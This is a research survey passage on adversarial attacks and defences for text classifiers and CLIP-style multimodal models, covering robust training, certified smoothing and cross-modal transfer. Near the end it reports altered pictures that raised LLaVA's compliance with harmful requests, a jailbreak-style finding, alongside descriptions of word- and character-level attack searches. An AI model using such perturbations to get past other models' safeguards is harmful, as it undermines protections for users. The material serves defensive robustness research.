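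Most of the evidence on whether defences and findings carry over from images to text comes from classifiers that give one label to a whole text, such as the topic of a news story or whether a film review is positive. There is less evidence for taggers, since Yasunaga and colleagues trained theirs on perturbed embeddings but tested them only on unaltered text.

### Perturbed embeddings or real words

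On images, the attacks used in training and testing both change pixel values. For text, the trainer has to choose between changing word vectors and changing the words themselves. Embedding-space training moves the word vectors along the gradient, which is quick but produces vectors that don't correspond to words. Word-level training searches for real edits that fool the model and trains on the edited text with its original label. This matches what an attacker does, but the search is slow. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), ordinary training of BERT on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, took 79 minutes, training with PGD on the embeddings took 158, and a word-level method called A2T took about 1,600.

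Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attacks. One attack, TextFooler, finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news texts, and up to 10% in the longer IMDB reviews. These are the accuracies:

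| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| With attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB, another embedding method | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
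| FreeLB without a length limit | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

On IMDB, all three embedding methods beat training on attacked texts. On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB did so only without its limit on the length of the perturbation. Removing this limit allows much larger perturbations, though they are still bounded, because each of the $t$ attack steps moves the embeddings by at most $\alpha$ and the total movement is therefore at most $t\alpha$. When Li and colleagues varied the limit for PGD training, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 21.8% with a limit of 0.01, 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with 1.

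Altinisik and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They measured how often attacks on two sets of film reviews succeeded, so lower is better here:

| Training | MR, TextFooler | MR, A2T | MR, mean of four attacks | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, mean of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 33.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Word-level, A2T | 77.9% | 27.6% | 56.1% | 86.5% | 51.1% | 59.5% |
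| Word-level, BERT-Attack | 79.3% | 26.5% | 56.1% | 72.8% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| Back-translation | 72.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| PGD on embeddings | 87.8% | 20.9% | 60.5% | 94.7% | 43.0% | 66.2% |

They conclude that word-level training is essential for text, but they limited the embedding perturbations to a length of 0.003. In the tests by Li and colleagues, even a limit of 0.01 gave hardly any protection. The two groups probably disagree mainly because Li and colleagues trained on much larger perturbations.

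The results also complicate the case for word-level training. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back without using an attack, did best on IMDB and about as well as word-level training on MR. The model trained in embedding space also resisted the A2T attack better than the model trained on A2T. A2T uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which words to replace, and embedding-space training changes that gradient. The model may be more robust to word swaps, or its gradient may have become less useful for choosing them.

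A more recent comparison, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), attacked every text in the test sets, using the attacks' default settings. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, TextFooler left ordinary BERT with 6.3% accuracy, compared with 12.6% after PGD training and 10.8% after FreeLB. The best defence reached 30.4% without adversarial training, by removing from each sentence's word vectors the direction along which they vary most. The same method raised the newer Qwen2.5 model's accuracy only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

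Adversarial training therefore usually makes text models harder to attack. It hasn't worked as well as it did for the best segmentation models, which kept most of their accuracy on PASCAL VOC under attacks at the perturbation budget they were trained for. A text classifier has no comparable budget, because the attacker's word swaps don't correspond to any particular perturbation length used in training.

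### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on clean images. In one experiment in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) puts the typical loss at about 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and about 15% on ImageNet.

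Li and colleagues found small gains on text with every embedding method in the table above. Other results are mixed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give full results for six datasets. FreeLB raised BERT's clean accuracy on all six, by up to 1.9 points, while PGD training lowered it on all six, by up to 0.9 points. These drops are far smaller than those on images.

Word-level training gives less consistent results. Altinisik and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and by more on unfamiliar text. When they trained on MR and tested on Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 87.1% to between 80.4% and 83.6%, while training with PGD on embeddings raised it to 88.2%. But in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), training with A2T raised clean accuracy in all but two cases. A version of A2T that took its replacement words from a language model tended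 to lower clean accuracy.

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong labels. The search may replace a word with one that changes the sentence's meaning, and training then teaches the model to keep the old label. This would also explain why the language-model version of A2T did worse, since a word that fits the sentence need not mean the same as the original. Back-translation takes the whole sentence into account, so it should change the meaning less often. It lowered scores on the original datasets by at most 0.3 points.

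The gains from embedding-space training need a different explanation, and the size of the perturbation is an obvious candidate. A one-variable model that Altinisik and colleagues analyse shows how this could work. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, and training penalises both its error and the change in its output when the input moves by $\delta$:

$$\sum_i\Big[(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+\big(\theta(x_i+\delta)-\theta x_i\big)^2\Big]$$

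The second term is just $\theta^2\delta^2$, and the best slope is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i(x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

This is ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, then $\delta=0.1$ shrinks the slope by about 1% and $\delta=1$ halves it. A small perturbation can therefore help a model that overfits, while a large one makes it ignore real differences between inputs. The perturbations that slightly improved part-of-speech taggers were tiny. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that some text defences also limit overfitting.

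Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, though. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on PGD perturbations from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler doubled, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%, higher than with ordinary training. They also found that adding attack steps beyond a certain point lowered both accuracies.

Another possible reason is the amount of data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* reports that its adversarially trained model classified the whole training set correctly, even under attack, so it could fit the data but generalised worse. The paper argues that adversarial training can need more examples to reach high clean accuracy. BERT learns from a huge amount of text before it is trained on film reviews, which may make up for the shortage. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the drop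 in clean accuracy on images to certain features that adversarial training has trouble learning.

The training recipes differ too. Altinisik and colleagues add the loss on the clean text to the loss on the perturbed text. Segmentation models trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images also kept most of their clean accuracy, but strong attacks broke them completely. Some of the contrast between images and text may therefore come from whether training mixes clean and attacked inputs or uses only attacked ones.

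Altinisik and colleagues also examined neurons in BERT models that they had trained to tag parts of speech. They picked the neurons most strongly linked to each tag and checked whether the words that activated them had that tag. Across the eight tags they list, 46% of the words matched in the ordinary model and 66% matched after PGD training on embeddings. They take this as a sign that this training makes neurons more specialised and so improves generalisation. The evidence is thin, because the match for past-tense verbs fell from five words out of five to none, and a simple classifier that used only the top ten neurons scored 35.3% with PGD training and 34.2% without it.

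The loss on images is not inevitable either. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* uses attacked images as extra training data to try to raise accuracy on clean ones. Published results do show a contrast between images and text, but it seems to depend at least as much on the training method as on the kind of input.

### From Gaussian noise to random words

Randomized smoothing works on images because the distributions of noisy copies around the original and the altered image overlap. Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, but a word can be swapped for a random member of a set of replacements, and the sets for two synonyms can overlap. *SAFER* uses this overlap to certify robustness. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word $x$ in each copy with a random member of a set $P_x$ of up to 100 related words, including $x$ itself, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions.

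Let $S_x$ be the list of synonyms that the attacker may substitute for $x$. The smallest overlap that any of these swaps can produce is

$$q_x=\min_{x'\in S_x}\frac{|P_x\cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

If the attacker changes several words, the share of votes for any class can change by at most $1-\prod q_x$, where the product runs over the changed words. The prediction is safe if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than twice that amount:

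$$p_A-p_B>2\Big(1-\prod q_x\Big)$$

Suppose the attacker changes ten words and each pair of sets shares 98 words out of 100. The product of the ten overlaps is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 37 percentage points. If the attacker changes 50 such words, no lead is large enough.

*SAFER* nevertheless certifies IMDB reviews of more than 200 words in which the attacker may change every word. It can do this because words linked by a chain of synonyms form a group, and all words in a group of at most 100 get the same set. Swapping one for another therefore leaves the distribution of random copies unchanged and doesn't weaken the certificate. Raising this limit brings more groups under the rule but also damages the text more. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy, sets of up to 100 gave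 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of up to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

With BERT, *SAFER* certified 87.4% of the IMDB reviews, whereas TextFooler cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model from 91% to 20.1%. But the guarantee covers only words on SAFER's synonym list, so a successful attack with other synonyms doesn't contradict it. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 46.6% when defender and attacker used the same list and 31.8% when their lists differed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found almost no benefit on SST-2, where accuracy under attack was 7.6% with SAFER and 6.3% with ordinary BERT.

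*CERT-ED* needs no synonym list. It deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability $p$, classifies many such copies and takes the vote. Suppose an attacker has replaced $r$ words. The changes can affect a copy only if at least one of the altered words survives the deletion, which happens with probability $1-p^r$. The winner therefore keeps its lead as long as $p_A-p_B>2(1-p^r)$, and solving for $r$ gives the number of edits that the certificate covers:

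$$r=\left\lfloor\log_p\!\Big(1-\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}\Big)\right\rfloor$$

The same formula holds if the attacker inserts or deletes words, or mixes all three kinds of edit.

Deleting 90% of the words allows a radius of at most 6, even if every copy gets the same label. The median radius on a set of emails checked for spam was exactly 6, so the deletion rate limited the guarantee for at least half of them. A higher rate allows a larger maximum radius but leaves the model fewer words. At 90%, an average IMDB review shrinks from 231 words to 23. The median radius on the reviews was 2, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. On the spam set, clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, presumably because a spam email contains many signs that it is spam.

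The three kinds of smoothing guarantee different things:

| Noise | What the attacker may change | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, for images | Any pixel values | A limited total length |
| Random synonyms, *SAFER* | Words, but only to listed synonyms | Every word in the text |
| Random deletion, *CERT-ED* | Any words, including insertions and deletions | A median of 2 to 8 words, depending on the dataset |

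### Certificates for language models

Smoothing only needs a model's answers, so it can also certify language models that people can use but not inspect. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT-3.5. The method uses a language model to pick out the most informative words of a text, then makes 1,000 copies with some of these words replaced by synonyms. It discards the copies whose meaning seems to have drifted and takes a vote among the rest. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. For RanMASK, an earlier method that hides words instead of replacing them, the radii were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

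The true radii could be smaller than the published ones, for two reasons. First, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and may affect which words are kept. Second, the proof seems to have a gap, because it relies on hidden words having no effect on the text the model receives. The method replaces a hidden word with one of its own synonyms, and a word that the attacker has changed will have different synonyms.

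Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, take a more general approach. They consider every possible noisy copy of the text and calculate how much the attacker's changes raise or lower each copy's probability. In the worst case for the defender, the model's right answers all fall on the copies that lose the most probability. Finding this worst case is a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag with the most valuable items that fit. With Gaussian noise, the same calculation gives the certificate used for images, so the principle carries over to text unchanged. They used this method to certify a GPT-4o-based safety detector, which flags harmful requests, against an average of 2.02 changed tokens (words or pieces of words).

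### Whether a small change keeps the meaning

Image researchers can call a model robust if small changes to the input don't change its prediction, because a change of 8/255 per pixel doesn't turn a road into a pedestrian. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this definition fails for text. Nearly all the vectors close to a word's embedding correspond to no word, so a model can fail the test because of an input that nobody could type. The test also covers too few rewordings, since a model that is robust around "the movie was good" will handle "the film was nice" but may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

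The most serious objection to making a model's answer constant around a word's embedding is that embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because people use them in similar sentences. A model that gives the same answer everywhere around "good" may have to give that answer for "bad" too. Certificates that count edits have a similar problem. If *CERT-ED* certifies a film review against any two edits, it also guarantees that inserting "not" won't change the label, even where it should.

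La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose measuring robustness to a linguistic rule instead. A rule, such as negation, turns a sentence into a set of new sentences whose correct labels are known and may differ from the original label. A model with normal accuracy $p$ is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new sentences is at least $p-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance.

One experiment tested small networks trained to be provably robust within small ranges around each embedding. On sentences with mixed sentiment, the accuracy of fully connected networks fell from 47% with ordinary training to between 28% and 29%. On sarcasm it fell from 51% to between 43% and 44%, and on negation it hardly changed. Convolutional networks' accuracy on negation rose from 38% to between 47% and 50%. Guessing would give about 50% on these two-way choices, so most of these models hadn't learned the phenomena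 in the first place. BERT, without any robust training, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. The experiment shows that the usual robust training doesn't teach a model to understand negation, though no one had claimed it would, and provides weaker evidence that such training does harm.

None of this shows how often real attacks change the meaning for a human reader. *SAFER* assumes that its synonyms keep the meaning but doesn't test this on people. Human judgements from attacks on taggers and entity recognisers suggest that this depends on the kind of edit. Readers coped well with look-alike letters, but some word swaps changed the sense or broke the grammar.

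One reply to the objection is to keep the image methods but apply them to better regions. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, showed why the usual regions fail, using a network that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The largest region they could verify around a sentence's embedding had a radius of 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart, so a guarantee for such a region probably covers no other sentence. They also tried to verify larger boxes around many sentences at once. This worked only after they cut the embeddings from 384 numbers to 30, and only for two boxes, which contained six and three versions of basically the same sentence with different typos.

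Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, instead build each region from rewordings of a sentence. They embed the sentence with several generated rewordings and draw the tightest box they can around them, rotating it to fit. They then run PGD inside the box during training and verify the network over the same box. These regions were easier to verify than the usual ones and contained more unseen rewordings. Part of the improvement came from the regions' better size and part from their shape.

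This approach depends on rewordings that preserve meaning. A language model turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which omits the question of whether the other party is human. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues therefore recommend checking rewordings with human judges and automatic similarity scores, and reporting how often a verified region contains sentences of the wrong class.

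How much the objection matters also depends on the task. "Good" and "bad" have opposite meanings but are both adjectives, so a part-of-speech tagger should treat them alike. An entity recogniser should treat most names of cities alike. The problem for these models is neighbouring words such as "changes" and "changed", which are close in meaning but can need different tags. A certificate for a tagger would have to exclude such swaps, which a list of synonyms chosen for sentiment analysis might not do.

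### Weak attacks on text

Many image defences looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak, and the same has happened with text. Li and colleagues tested two versions of SAFER that differ only in how they combine the model's outputs on noisy copies of the text. Under the TextFooler attack on AG News, averaging the model's scores gave 31.8% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 78.6%. For a version of RanMASK that hides 5% of the words, the figures were 21.5% and 68.6%.

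TextFooler replaces words one at a time and keeps the swaps that lower the score of the correct class. When nearly all the copies vote the same way, that score stays close to 100% until the prediction is about to flip, so the attack can't use it to identify helpful swaps. This closely resembles gradient masking on images. Some of the 47-point gain may be real, but Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a new defence, because no effective attack on voting existed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where stronger tests sharply reduced the apparent robustness of safety training and of the defences added to it.

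A text defence also looks stronger than it is when its designers know the attack in advance. Besides SAFER, Li and colleagues tested two defences that train on regions around a word's synonyms, and both were about 7 to 16 points more accurate under attack when they used the attacker's own synonym list. A segmentation model gets a similar advantage when researchers test it only with the attack used in its training.

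Strengthening a robustness test is harder for text than for images. On images, an evaluator can add attack steps or change the loss while keeping the perturbation budget fixed, so every extra error is a failure of the model. A text attack can also be strengthened by allowing looser synonyms or more word changes, but some of its successes are then sentences whose correct label has changed. Li and colleagues limited the number of replacement words for this reason. They also limited the number of queries and left out slower searches that usually fool models more often, arguing that almost no model can withstand a huge number of queries. Their best defence kept 51.5% accuracy on AG News under these limits, but an attacker using more queries or a slower search could probably lower it further with the same synonyms.

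## Whether a robust image encoder protects text, and the reverse

To test whether one model can resist attacks on both images and text, most researchers use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP has two separate networks, an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Each turns its input into a single vector, and training placed the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together.

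CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. It can also classify text if the user supplies one picture per class, such as a sports photograph for sports news.

### Holding an attacked image in place

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made the image encoder robust with a method called FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. Its loss for an image $x$ is

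$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. Ten steps of PGD look for the perturbation that moves the image's vector furthest. The training update then pulls that vector back to where the original CLIP put the clean image. Clean images also keep roughly their old vectors, so the new encoder can replace the old one in software built on CLIP without retraining the rest.

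Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change to the image vector can't change its similarity to any caption $t$ by much:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

For example, if a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than about 0.1. The same algebra works for any two image vectors, including when one comes from an attacked image. But the caption's vector must stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker edits the caption.

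An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures with the usual classification loss. These are the accuracies when both methods used a budget of 2/255 in training:

| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
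| FARE | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, while FARE uses no labels and loses less clean accuracy on other datasets. FARE doesn't need captions either, so *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) could apply it to DINO, which has no text encoder.

### The same objective for text

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, carried the objective over to captions. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder with the loss

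$$L_{\text{text}}(\psi,t)=\max_{\substack{d_{\text{Lev}}(t,t')\le k\\ t'\in C(t)}}\big\|\psi(t')-\psi_{\text{orig}}(t)\big\|_2^2$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ counts how many characters an attacker must insert, delete or replace to turn $t$ into $t'$. The set $C(t)$ contains the edits the trainer allows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character edits because word swaps often change a sentence's meaning.

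PGD can't carry out this maximisation on text, so LEAF searches in two steps. With one edit allowed and 50 tries per step, it works as follows:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption, each of which is either a character or a gap between characters. Put a space in each position in turn, and keep the position where the space moves the caption's vector furthest from its original place.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position, and keep the one that moves the vector furthest.

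If the budget allows more edits, the search repeats both steps. It can miss the worst edit because a letter may do the most damage in a different place than a space does. But it always evaluates 100 captions per edit, however long the caption is, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch at once.

The alternative was Charmer, a more thorough attack that needs more computation as the text gets longer. Its strongest version took 118 seconds to attack a batch of 128 sentences, its fastest version took 15, and LEAF took about 3. After one round of training on a small CLIP model, accuracy under attack was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with either version of Charmer, so LEAF's cruder search left the model only slightly less robust.

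With one try per step, LEAF trains the encoder on random edits without searching. This raised accuracy under a one-character attack on AG News by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for the full search. More than half of the benefit therefore comes from exposing the encoder to damaged words, much as random characters helped part-of-speech taggers withstand look-alike letters.

### Crossing ordinary and robust encoders

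Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined each kind of image encoder with each kind of text encoder. On ImageNet the attacker could change the picture by up to 2/255, and on AG News the attacker could change one character, using Charmer. These are the accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
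| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Only the pair with two robust encoders is robust on both tasks. Adding a robust text encoder to a robust image encoder raises accuracy on attacked text from 44.5% to 63.2% (63.3% in the paper's introduction). The robust image encoder alone does not change accuracy on attacked text, and the robust text encoder alone leaves accuracy on attacked images at zero. Two larger CLIP models show the same pattern.

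FARE's objective therefore worked on text once LEAF had replaced the search, but the protection stayed in the encoder that received the training.

This result was almost inevitable, because CLIP's encoders share no weights and FARE and LEAF train each one separately. An attacked image passes only through the image encoder, so a robust text encoder can only shift the embeddings of the class captions that CLIP compares with the image. The result is solid evidence about CLIP, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a model that processes images and text with the same layers.

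The robust image encoder seems to have embedded the four class pictures slightly better, without making the text any harder to attack. The table's only hint of an interaction is that accuracy on attacked text is 3 points higher with two robust encoders than with a robust text encoder alone. But clean accuracy on AG News is also 4 points higher with both, and the attack leaves 81% of it in each case.

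The text protection is also incomplete. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, changing one character left CLIP with 6.8% accuracy when both encoders were ordinary and 23.2% when both were robust, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Image search gave better results. The attacker changed two characters in a search query to push its vector towards that of an unrelated sentence. Ordinary CLIP ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of clean queries and 30.7% of attacked ones. With two robust encoders, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%.

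Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test an attacker who alters a picture and a caption together.

### How text training can damage image accuracy

Making one encoder robust didn't protect the other, but training the text encoder could reduce accuracy on image classification. When LEAF's training allowed any one-character edit, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, although the image encoder hadn't changed. With two edits allowed, it fell to 53.3%.

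CLIP recognises an ImageNet picture by comparing it with 1,000 captions that differ only in the class name. Changing one character can turn "bear" into "beer", and training on this edit teaches the text encoder to give the two words the same vector. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the distances between the captions of ten classes shrank as the training attack grew stronger. Clean accuracy on AG News stayed at 78% because the dataset has only four topics and much longer texts.

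This is La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's objection to robust training on text, but here the cost is measurable and appears in the other modality.

To fix this, LEAF restricts the edits in $C(t)$ to those that leave the caption with fewer English words than before, so an edit has to break a word and can't turn it into another one. "Grizzly" may become "!rizzly", but "bear" may not become "beer". With this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy was 72.6%, 7 points higher than without it, while accuracy on attacked news fell from 66.3% to 63.2%.

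The right rule depends on the task. The tests on AG News did not impose such a rule on the attacker, because one new word rarely changes a news story's topic. The rule would be useful for a part-of-speech tagger, because it would exclude the change from "changes" to "changed".

### Training CLIP on one kind of attack or both

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, gave protection a better chance to spread. Their method, MMCoA, pulls the vector of an attacked image towards that of its clean caption, and the vector of an attacked caption towards that of its clean image. Each half of the training therefore uses both encoders. They also ran the halves separately and measured these accuracies on ImageNet:

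| Attacks used in training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Images only | 53.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Text only | 51.5% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 8.0% |
| Images and text | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Training on attacked images did not protect against text attacks. Training on attacked text raised accuracy under image attack to only 3.1%, slightly below the 3.9% reached by ordinary fine-tuning on clean ImageNet data.

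Robustness seems to transfer more between images and text on CIFAR-10, where text-only training raised accuracy under image attack from 9.3% to 28.9%, and image-only training raised accuracy under text attack from 79.7% to 86.8%. But ordinary fine-tuning raised them to 63.9% and 96.2%, so we can't credit the gains to training on attacks. They probably come from adapting CLIP to ten familiar classes.

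The best evidence that one kind of training helps the other is in the last row of the table. Adding text attacks to image attacks raised accuracy under image attack from 32.6% to 46.6%, though much of this gain follows from the rise in clean accuracy, from 53.5% to 67.8%. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the combined method. When Zhou, Bai and colleagues ran TeCoA, which trains only on attacked images, with its own tuned settings, it reached 41.5%, about 5 points below the combined method. On 14 datasets that they hadn't used for training, TeCoA did slightly better than the combined method against image attacks.

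Their attacks have weaknesses too. Each step of the image attack is as large as its whole budget of 1/255, so the attack can do little to refine the perturbation. Against the original CLIP, attacking both the image and the text reduced accuracy less than attacking the image alone, although an attacker who can change both should do at least as well. The text attack mostly replaces the name of the class, so the new caption may correctly describe a different class. These problems make the absolute scores unreliable, but nothing in the scores suggests that training on one kind of attack protects against the other.

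### Shared vectors and shared layers

Some newer models place more than two kinds of input in one vector space. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three of these models with a perturbation budget of 2/255. In UniBind, which handles six kinds of input, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 4.0% on ImageNet images, from 70.6% to 7.7% on sounds and from 71.8% to 0.0% on three-dimensional point clouds. Liao and colleagues conclude that a shared space doesn't guarantee that robustness extends across modalities.

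Their defence adds a small trained network for each kind of input, but its scores are hard to believe. On thermal images, one version was right 74.5% of the time on clean inputs and 98.6% under attack. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a proper attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The test probably used attacks that were prepared against the undefended model and had patterns the added network had learned to recognise. *RLBind* (2025) also argues that FARE leaves inputs other than images unprotected, and proposes training that aligns attacked and clean inputs across modalities.

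Chatbots that accept pictures usually pass them through an image encoder and give the result to a language model. Both the weakness and the protection seem to come from the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues used OpenFlamingo to create adversarial pictures, then gave them to LLaVA, a chatbot with the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the attacked ones. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same attacked pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested one language model with different image encoders and found that attacks transferred poorly between families of encoders.

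A robust image encoder also doesn't protect a chatbot against harmful text. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with a picture. With an unaltered picture, 12 requests succeeded with the original encoder and 13 with FARE, the robust one. Altering the picture by up to 16/255 to make LLaVA comply raised the count to 24 with the original encoder but only to 15 with FARE. FARE therefore blocked most of the effect of altering the picture, but it did not reduce the number of requests that succeeded through their wording alone. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, since stronger attacks may exist.

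One study did find that robustness transferred, though from text to speech and not between text and images. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) trained speech-translation models on adversarial text and found that they became better at translating adversarial speech. Models with closer vectors for speech and text did better. Unlike CLIP, these models pass both kinds of input through the same translation network, which the researchers first trained on mixtures of speech and text. Shared layers may allow protection to spread, but the evidence for this is thin, because the comparison covers only a few training methods and a correlation among them doesn't isolate the cause.

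### Robust CLIP encoders in segmentation

The tests on CLIP described so far measure whether it picks the right class or finds the right picture, and CLIP represents each input as one vector. None of these tests involves tagging or segmentation.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) come closest to a segmentation test. They attached CLIPSeg, a decoder that marks the region described by a phrase, to ordinary and robust CLIP encoders, including four trained with FARE. But their images contain no computed perturbations. Some have misleading words written on them, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat, and others are unusual photographs or generated scenes that classifiers tend to get wrong.

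Segmentation quality fell substantially on the images with misleading words and on the generated scenes. Jia and colleagues found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases across their tasks. It correctly classified only 31.6% of photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. FARE could hardly have fixed this problem, because its training target is the original encoder's vector for the same image, even when that vector reflects a written word rather than what the picture shows.

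A fuller test would attack a text-prompted segmentation model through the image and through the prompt, making each encoder robust in turn, but no such test seems to exist. Attacking the image alone can be enough to defeat such a model, since one universal perturbation made SAM 3 fail on prompts the attacker hadn't changed.

A robust CLIP encoder may not even protect segmentation against altered images. FARE trains the encoder to keep its final vector for the whole image stable, but CLIPSeg also uses features from the encoder's middle layers, which FARE's loss doesn't constrain directly. Robust ImageNet classifiers did give segmentation models a better starting point, but those models were then trained on attacked images with correct label maps. Tagging has the same problem, because LEAF stabilizes one vector for a whole caption, while a tagger needs a reliable vector for every word.
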